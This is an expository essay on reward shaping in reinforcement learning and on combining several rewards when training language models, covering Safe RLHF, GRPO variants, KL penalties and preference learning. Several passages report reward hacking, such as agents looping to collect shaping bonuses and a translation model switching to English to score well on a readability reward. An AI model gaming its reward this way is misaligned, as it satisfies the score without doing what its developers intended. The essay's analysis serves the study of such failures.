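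With the wall and the larger view, agents already learned well without shaping, and neither potential made a clear difference. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential significantly slowed learning. Seven runs with the walking-distance potential succeeded, but three never reached the goal reliably. In those three, the agent moved in loops until time ran out.

Part of the reward for looping is easy to calculate. One step's shaping reward splits into two parts:

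γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The first part measures progress. When the potential is negative, the second part adds a small bonus at every step, even if the agent only turns on the spot. At a potential of −1 and γ = 0.99, this bonus adds up to 3.24 over 324 steps. Discounting makes it harmless in theory, but in the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected undiscounted totals of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for episodes that reached the goal.

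Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end of an episode, which turns the per-step bonus for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the loops were about as common as before. The bonus therefore can't be the whole cause, and the full cause is still unknown.

In another test, 20 agents received a bonus for any increase in the straight-line potential, with no deduction for moving away. None of them learned either task. Like the bicycle, they circled and kept collecting the bonus.

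### What the agent can't see

The original theorem compares policies that choose actions from the full state. An agent with a limited view may have to act the same way in two different places because they look alike. The guarantee survives this, because the shaping rewards telescope along any path, whatever the agent sees. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping changes the difference between any two policies' returns by at most

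2γ³²⁴ max|Φ|,

which is about 0.08 if no potential exceeds 1 in size. This remainder exists because they treated the time limit as an interruption, not a true ending, and left the potential there uncancelled.

Shaping can still make learning harder. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from what the agent sees. With shaping, the critic has to predict the ordinary return minus the potential, and the potential depends on a map the agent doesn't have. Suppose the agent sees the same blank wall from two places, one 2 steps from the goal and the other 12. Without shaping, the returns from these places differ by roughly 0.1. With the walking-distance potential, they differ by roughly 0.7, but the critic has to give the same prediction for both because the agent sees the same thing.

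A smaller view could also make the potential more useful, since the shaping reward then provides information the agent lacks. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had registered a test of whether a smaller view increases the benefit of shaping, measured by the number of steps between crossing the line and reaching the goal. They detected no difference, but their estimates were too uncertain to rule one out.

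### A bonus for stepping into the lava

Both potentials increased the number of early deaths in lava. Suppose a square beside the lava has a potential of −5. Stepping into the lava ends the episode, so the potential there must be zero, and the shaping reward is

0.99 × 0 − (−5) = +5.

A safe step towards the goal, to a square with a potential of −4, gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, so the shaping reward for the fatal step is almost five times as large.

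The agent's remaining shaping rewards are worth 5 after discounting whether it dies or continues to the goal, and if it reaches the goal it also receives the task reward. But dying gives it the 5 immediately, while the rewards for continuing are spread over many steps, and an agent that has never reached the goal hasn't learned to expect them.

Lowering the potential beside the lava to warn the agent only increases the bonus for stepping into the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar subtracted about 0.12 from the straight-line potential on those squares. Learning was no faster, and 56 per cent of early episodes ended in lava, compared with 53 per cent before. The opening is in the same row as the lava, so the lower potential also discouraged the agent from taking the only safe way through.

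Raising every potential outside the terminal states by 5 would reduce the bonus for dying to zero, but it would also subtract 5 from the reward for the last step into the goal. If the square before the goal has a potential of −1, the shift raises it to 4, and reaching the goal with a task reward of 1 then earns −3. As with the race car, the designer has to use the task reward to distinguish good endings from bad ones. In the example, a penalty of more than 3.96 for entering the lava would give the safe step the higher immediate reward. Giving the lava a potential of −10 would also work, since the fatal step would then earn −4.9, but this amounts to adding a task penalty, and the guarantee no longer holds.

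### Offset and scale

Fixed potentials act like starting values, so their effect depends on the values the agent already has. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens the first time a Q-learner tries an action. If all its Q-values start at Q₀, the update raises the action's value only if the shaped reward is greater than

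(1 − γ)Q₀.

An agent that usually takes the highest-valued action will then repeat it. Ideally, steps towards a higher potential would exceed this limit, while steps backwards or in place would not.

They illustrate the problem on a 25-by-25 grid with the ideal potential, which gives the best actions a shaped value of zero and all others less. Yet agents with starting values of 1 or −1 hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. At 1, every action disappoints, so the agent has to try them all repeatedly. At −1, almost any action looks better than an untried one, so the agent keeps repeating whatever it happened to do first. By their argument, the ideal starting value is slightly below zero. (The published value for the fastest agents is 0.01, which seems to be missing a minus sign.)

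Designers can shift the potential if they can't easily control a neural network's starting values. Let r be the usual task reward per step. Adding b/(γ − 1) to every potential outside the terminal states changes the reward on ordinary steps by b, and the right choice is

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

In a grid where each step has a reward of 0, only agents with the matching shift learned the best route within 250,000 steps. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and each step has a reward of −1. With a neural network, a shift of b = 1 gave the best results on this task.

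The shift can recreate the lava problem. With γ at 0.95, a reward of −1 per step and starting values of 0, the correct b is 1, which lowers the potentials by 20. Any step that ends the episode then earns an extra 20. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero when the time limit cut an episode short, so the agent could earn this bonus without reaching the goal. Some of their agents kept returning to a square where time had once run out. Runs with the correct shift either succeeded very quickly or failed throughout.

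The same rule may also explain QL-λ's collapse, although nobody has tested this. The automated scheme gives even the automaton's normal state a positive potential, because a violation is always possible later. If that potential is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, a step that stays in the normal state has a shaping cost of −0.005. QL-λ subtracted ten times the cost in this world, so every uneventful step gets a bonus of 0.05. If its Q-values start at zero, such a step looks better than an untried action, which gives the agent a reason to keep doing nothing useful. The cycle-based scheme adds no such bonus because it gives the normal state a potential of zero.

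The scale of the potential matters too. If the only task reward is 1 at the goal and Q-values start at 0, Müller and Kudenko's conditions require potentials between 0 and 1. If the square before the goal has a potential of 5, the final step earns 1 − 5 = −4. Large positive potentials can also make a step toward the goal earn a negative reward. With γ at 0.99, moving from a potential of 100 to 101 earns 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01. Potentials that grow exponentially reduce this problem because the smallest improvement that earns a positive reward is the same at every level.

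### Clipping, normalising and replaying rewards

Programs that train neural networks often alter rewards before the agent learns from them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) considers when optimality guarantees still hold under features of modern training such as reward normalisation and replay buffers, which store past experience for reuse. The examples below are derived from the definitions, not from experiments, and ignore discounting.

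Some programs clip every reward to between −1 and 1. Suppose a robot climbs five floors by the stairs, gaining 1 point of potential per floor, and takes the lift back down. Its shaping rewards are +1 five times and then −5, which add up to zero. Clipping turns the −5 into −1, so each round trip earns 4 points and the robot is rewarded for repeating it. Clipping only the task reward, and then adding the shaping reward, avoids this.

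Normalisation commonly divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread. A constant divisor would be harmless, but if the divisor is 2 when the agent enters a state with a potential of 4, and 4 when it leaves, the agent gains 2 and loses only 1. Some programs also subtract the average reward. Müller and Kudenko point out that changing every reward by a constant is equivalent to using a constant potential, except that nothing cancels that potential at the end of the episode, so the best policy may change.

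With replay, old shaping rewards distort learning only if the potential changes during training. Suppose a state's potential is 1 early on and 3 later, and two equally good routes lead to it. If the agent used the first route early and the second late, its memory holds entry bonuses of 1 for the first and 3 for the second. The deductions for leaving the state don't depend on the route, and they average 2 if the memory holds equally many visits from each period. The first route then seems to lose 1 point and the second to gain 1, even though the shaping cancelled on every visit.

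A program can avoid this by storing only the task reward and recalculating the shaping reward from the current potential at each replay, as Freitag and colleagues did with the weights on their behaviour terms. But the agent's existing Q-values still reflect the old potential, and Müller and Kudenko warn that these values may be too high or too low for the agent to benefit from the new one. Bahrpeyma considers it an unresolved question how fast a shaping reward can change without destabilising the learner.

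### What to measure

A low accident rate can be a sign that the agent has learned nothing. In LavaCrossing, the agents with the one-sided bonus died least often in early training, in 7.7 per cent of episodes, because they were going round in circles. In a similar case from Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments, the agent had to keep a data buffer from emptying and lost 1 point whenever it chose the fast setting. SEM, one of the methods they compared, never let the buffer run empty because it chose the fast setting on all 40 steps, which gave it the worst possible return.

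Measuring only final success can miss harm during training. With the smaller view in LavaCrossing, the walking-distance potential raised final success from 71 to 89 per cent but more than doubled the share of early episodes that ended in lava, each of which would be a crash outside a simulator.

Averages are misleading when some runs fail completely. With the smaller view in SimpleCrossing, seven of the ten agents trained with the walking-distance potential reached a final success of at least 0.94 and the other three never learned, so the average of 0.68 doesn't describe a typical run. Someone who trains a single agent needs to know the chance of failure, which ten runs can only roughly estimate at three in ten.

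Another easy check is to compare the total shaped reward of successful and failed episodes, which revealed that looping collected more reward than reaching the goal. A designer can also repeat the training after adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. If the potential meets the theorem's conditions, this shift leaves the best policy unchanged, so a consistent difference in results across many runs must come from how the agent learns.

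## Language models trained on several rewards

A language model learns to write by imitating a large body of text before reinforcement learning begins, so its developers start with a usable policy, whereas the agents that crossed the lava had to learn everything during training. The developers then train the model on several scores, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and format. They usually also penalise it for moving away from a reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this stage.

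A program can compute some of these scores, such as whether code passes its tests. Others come from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they prefer. Developers call training on such comparisons reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### The penalty and its optimum

We can treat a whole answer as a single action. For a prompt x and an answer y, let r(x, y) be the weighted sum of all the scores. The model π maximises the average of

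r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model π_ref. It is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as π favours answers that π_ref seldom gives. The best policy is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

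β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and their combined rewards are 0 and 1. The optimal model gives the second answer with probability 0.2e/(0.8 + 0.2e), or about 0.40, when β = 1, and about 0.93 when β = 0.25. A model that always gave the second answer would get a reward of 1, but at β = 1 a penalty of log 5, or about 1.61, would reduce its score to −0.61. At the same β, the reference model scores 0.20 and the optimal model about 0.30.

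Adding a reward that depends only on the prompt does not change the optimal policy, because it multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by Z(x). A developer could therefore assign a potential to every unfinished answer to guide the model word by word. Without discounting, and with the potential of finished answers set to zero, this adds only −Φ(x) to the total reward, which depends only on the prompt.

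Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is optimal in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it can here, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

### How far the penalty protects safety

Like other regularisers, the penalty moves the optimum, in this case towards the reference model's behaviour, whether good or bad. If that model gives a harmful answer 20 per cent of the time, the penalty opposes training that lowers this rate. Reducing it to 0.1 per cent means dividing the odds by about 250, so the harmful answer's reward must be 5.5β lower than that of the alternatives. No finite difference in reward reduces the harmful answer's probability to zero.

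The combined reward also lets a gain on one objective offset a loss on another. Because r is a sum, exp(r/β) is a product with one factor per objective. With β at 0.25, losing 1 weighted point on harmlessness divides an answer's odds by about 55, and gaining 1 weighted point on helpfulness restores them.

### Separate scores for help and harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treated helpfulness and harmlessness as separate objectives. They describe the method as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. One of their examples is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full reply is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so a person asked to pick the better answer must decide for themselves which objective matters more. Crowdworkers instead ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also marked each answer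 as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model. Rankings alone don't set a boundary between safe and harmful answers. Adding 2 to the cost of every answer to a prompt leaves their order unchanged but can push all of them over a limit, the same problem that a shaping potential caused with thresholds. The safety marks fix the zero point, because the cost model is trained to give answers marked unsafe a cost above zero and those marked safe a cost below it.

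Dai and colleagues first wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this. They limited the average cost instead, using a Lagrange multiplier. Very safe answers can then offset harmful ones. If safe answers cost −2 and harmful ones 8, a model that gives harmful answers a fifth of the time has an average cost of zero. A stricter limit reduces the share of harmful answers but doesn't rule them out.

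The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and repeated the process three times, looking for new prompts that broke the model's safety. Human evaluators judged the final model more helpful and less harmful. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports the same two improvements for Alpaca-7B, but measured by learned reward and cost models rather than human evaluators.

Dai and colleagues also compared their method with a baseline that puts fixed weights on the two scores. They call this baseline "Reward Shaping" and cite the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, but a learned harm score with a fixed weight is not a difference of potentials, so that paper's theorem doesn't cover it.

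*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the whole problem as reward minus β times the KL divergence, subject to a limit on average cost. In a version for models that also handle images, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) includes the KL term in both the reward and the cost, then divides by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier. The reason for this arrangement is easy to see if the program deducts the same penalty k from the reward and adds it to the cost:

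[(r − k) − λ(c + k)]/(1 + λ) = (r − λc)/(1 + λ) − k.

The distance penalty then keeps the same strength however large the multiplier grows.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. The paper's method replaces the limit on average cost with one that holds with high confidence. Another successor, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs, which helps stop safe answers from offsetting harmful ones.

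### When one reward dominates

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need a critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and the program adds up the rewards of each. An answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is

A = (total reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that the rewards that vary most influence the advantage most. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on training, even if the designer considers them equally important.

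Their remedy, MO-GRPO, subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together. This makes both correlations in the example 0.71. They tested it on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The table shows results for a small Llama model. The last column gives GPT-4o-mini's comparison of each model's translations with those of the untrained model.

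| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability score favoured texts without difficult Japanese words. Under GRPO, the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters and answered in simple English. The same thing happened with Chinese. After GRPO training, 68.7 per cent of outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7 per cent before training and 5.6 per cent with MO-GRPO.

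When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for answers in the wrong language, GRPO's share of such answers fell to 1.2 per cent and its win rate rose to 71.5 per cent, close to the 74.0 per cent for the new method, MO-GRPO. But a developer can add such a penalty only after noticing the fault. Scaling each reward with a mean and standard deviation measured in advance also prevented the problem, which suggests that the rewards need sensible scales but that these need not be calculated within each group.

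Balanced rewards can also cancel each other. In a test on general instructions, one reward tended to favour longer answers and the other penalised answers that strayed from a target length. After training with MO-GRPO, both scores were almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter, but a developer who wanted better answers would have gained little from the training. They warn that equal influence is unsuitable when priorities differ, as with safety and style, and suggest adding weights after normalisation.

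### Normalising each reward

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA reached nearly the same formula in *GDPO*, starting from a different problem. In their example, two answers are each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although in the second case the better answer meets both aims instead of one. GDPO normalises each reward before adding them, which gives sums of −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. It then rescales the sums across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

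GDPO does not always separate answers that GRPO treats alike. Liu and colleagues mention three answers with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one objective and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO provides no learning signal, but Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. Each normalised reward is non-zero, but each answer's two normalised rewards are equal and opposite, so with equal weights they cancel and the advantages are zero under GDPO too.

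Normalising each reward separately can keep the penalty for a rare harmful answer large when another reward varies more. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are safe and score 1, while one is harmful and scores 0. The standard deviation is 0.25, so the harmful answer receives −3.75 from the safety reward. If the program instead adds a helpfulness score with a standard deviation of 2 before normalising, the safety reward contributes only about −0.47. But if all 16 answers are safe, or all 16 are harmful, the safety reward contributes nothing under either method. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand answers will produce one in only about 1.6 per cent of groups of 16.

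Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on calls to software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model made correct calls 32.8 per cent of the time with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. A simpler change is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does according to Liu and colleagues. With two answers, this distinguishes total rewards of 1 and 2, but in the tool test the model used the correct format 0 per cent of the time.

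### Rewarding one thing only if another holds

In a second test, models had to solve competition mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models write in). They received one reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within the limit. The models learned to write short answers within about 100 training steps, and their accuracy fell at first. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. The models clearly wrote more long answers only when the weight was reduced to 0.25.

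Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

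With separate rewards, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1, but with the condition, the wrong answer scores 0. The condition therefore changes how answers rank, while GDPO changes how the training algorithm turns scores into updates. In this test, the condition raised GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points. GDPO's advantage over GRPO was 2.9 points without the condition and 4.4 with it.

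A developer could use the same device for safety by rewarding helpfulness only when an answer is harmless. The ranked potential for race cars worked similarly, giving no credit for progress once the car was too close to a wall. However, if the harm score wrongly marks a safe answer as harmful, the model gets no reward for that answer's helpfulness.

A third test added a reward for code that runs without errors. On one set of programming problems, CodeContests, this reduced the share of faulty programs from 13.2 to 2.5 per cent with GDPO and from 14.1 to 3.9 per cent with GRPO, while the share of tests passed hardly changed. Adding the reward affected the share of faulty programs more than the choice of method did.

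Other groups soon adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that improves prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) combines it with a KL penalty to train a model that searches for information.

### Fixed penalties in a knowledge editor

*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the side effects of changing what a language model says about one fact. Its system makes the change by putting examples into the prompt, without retraining the model. In one test, the model should say that Ivan Ivanov-Vano spoke French instead of Russian, but still say that Vladimir Smirnov speaks Russian. An earlier system, DR-IKE, received reward only for the new fact. It learned to discard all examples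 that protected neighbouring facts, and the model then said that Smirnov spoke French too.

In the new system, MO-IKE, a small network chooses the examples one at a time and decides when to stop. Its reward is 1 if the model states the new fact, minus 1 if the model fails on a paraphrased question, and minus 1 if it gets a neighbouring fact wrong. The table shows success rates with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

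| System | New fact | Paraphrased question | Neighbouring fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR-IKE | 85.0% | 77.0% | 34.7% |
| MO-IKE without penalties | 91.3% | 77.0% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrase penalty only | 92.0% | 79.0% | 52.0% |
| Neighbour penalty only | 86.0% | 71.0% | 57.7% |
| Both penalties | 92.0% | 79.0% | 57.7% |

MO-IKE preserved 23 percentage points more of the neighbouring facts than DR-IKE did, but about 15 of these points appeared even without penalties, so they must come from other changes, such as letting the network choose and order all types of example. The remaining gain of about 8 points is close to the variation between runs. Over five runs, MO-IKE preserved 63.4 per cent of neighbouring facts on average, compared with 41.0 per cent for DR-IKE. The table's figure for MO-IKE, 57.7 per cent, is almost 6 points below its average.

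Wang and colleagues start from a constrained problem but state that they don't solve one, because the penalty weights stay fixed. Raising either weight from 1 to 100 left the rate for neighbouring facts at 57.7 per cent. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that a designer couldn't protect more facts by raising the penalty. Wang and colleagues suspect that there is a limit to how well examples in a prompt can protect the model's other knowledge.

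### When the reward itself is wrong

Balancing several rewards doesn't help if they fail to measure what people want. A model that exploits this failure is reward hacking, as the translator did when it wrote English to score well on Japanese readability. The KL penalty makes hacking harder but may not prevent it. If the reference model gives a bad answer 0.1 per cent of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer 2 points above all the others, then by the formula for the optimum the bad answer's probability rises to 0.7 per cent at β = 1 and to 75 per cent at β = 0.25.

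*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which plays the same role as the reference model. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when an agent optimises the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's cases, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. Among human drivers, a higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys, but the correlation breaks down once an agent maximises speed.

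They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A bound of this kind follows in a few steps from the definitions. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the base policy's average, and let ρ be their correlation. The true reward is then ρ times the proxy plus an error, which under the base policy is uncorrelated with the proxy and has variance 1 − ρ². How much the error can hurt a new policy depends on the chi-squared divergence,

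χ² = Σ π_ref(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]².

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

true gain ≥ ρ · (proxy gain) − √[(1 − ρ²)χ²].

With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.4 and no longer guarantees an improvement. With a better proxy, the agent can move further from the base policy before the guarantee is lost.

The two penalties affect rare answers very differently. Under a KL penalty, the ratio π/π_ref grows exponentially with the reward, while under a chi-squared penalty it grows only linearly. Suppose we set the strength of the chi-squared penalty so that the probability of the good answer in the first example again rises from 20 to 93 per cent. The probability of the bad answer with the mistaken bonus of 2 points then rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent, compared with 75 per cent under the KL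 penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, not only how they choose actions within a state. If the delivery robot takes one unusual turn and otherwise drives like the base policy, it may spend the rest of the trip in the china showroom. A penalty based on visits counts every step it takes there, whereas one based on action choices counts only the turn. The two penalties are equivalent for a language model that picks a whole answer at once.

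They tested these penalties on traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF, using an additional network to estimate how far the agent's visits diverged from the base policy's. Penalties on visits gave a higher true reward in all four settings. Penalties on actions were difficult to tune in some settings, either failing to stop the hacking or leaving the agent little room to improve. The chi-squared versions were generally less sensitive to the chosen penalty strength. However, the guarantee is only relative to the base policy, so it is of little use if that policy is already unsafe.

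A developer can also limit the reward. If all combined rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can change the odds between any two answers by at most a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 0.25 this factor is about 55, so the bad answer can't rise above 5.2 per cent, however wrong its score is. The same limit weakens penalties for real harm, because an answer that the reference model gives 20 per cent of the time can't fall below about 0.5 per cent.

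Developers usually limit a reward by passing it through an S-shaped curve. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt is harmless without the curve, but with it can change how much those rewards differ. For example, the logistic curve turns rewards of 0 and 1 into 0.50 and 0.73. Adding 3 to both rewards first gives 0.95 and 0.98, so the difference almost disappears. The developer therefore needs to centre the rewards for each prompt before applying the curve.

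### What people's comparisons leave open

Reward models usually assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards. Comparisons therefore can't identify a constant added to the rewards of all answers to the same prompt, but this doesn't matter for training because the constant doesn't change the optimum. With several hidden rewards, comparisons leave more about the rewards undetermined, and some of this does affect training.

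Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people choose among four responses: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. In their model, the differences between the options affect the probability of each response only through their sum and how widely they are spread across objectives. A large sum makes a clear preference likely, and a wide spread makes "incomparable" likely. A parameter g sets how strongly people react to the spread.

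Drago and colleagues prove what even unlimited data of this kind can establish:

- The sum of the rewards is always identifiable.
- With two objectives, the data don't show which is which, or how strongly they conflict.
- With three or more, infinitely many different sets of rewards fit the data equally well.

Suppose one option is better than another by 5 points on helpfulness and 1 on safety. The sum of these differences is 6, and each is 2 away from their average of 3. If we double those distances and halve g, the differences become 7 and −1, but people would still give each response with the same probability. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the more helpful option is slightly safer or slightly more dangerous. Swapping the two differences also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a designer wouldn't know which of the two learned rewards should have a safety threshold.

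With three objectives, differences of (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and spread, because the second reverses each of the first's deviations from the average of 1. This reversal makes an option that is better on the first objective worse on it, and no comparison would reveal the change.

An agent trained on the equally weighted sum is unaffected, because the sum is known. Drago and colleagues also prove that, for two objectives, policies found with other weights are Pareto-optimal for the true rewards if the designer sets g at least as high as its true value. The agent may then miss part of the Pareto front. With three objectives, the guarantee is exact only for weights close to equal and approximate for the rest. With more than three, it becomes very weak. These results assume that the model of human responses is correct, the designer knows the number of objectives, and the rewards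 are weighted sums of known features.

The ambiguity comes from asking one question about several objectives. In Safe RLHF, the crowdworkers answered separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, so Dai and colleagues knew which reward was which, and the safety labels gave the cost a meaningful zero. A data set that records only which answer people preferred overall can't supply that information, however many comparisons it contains.
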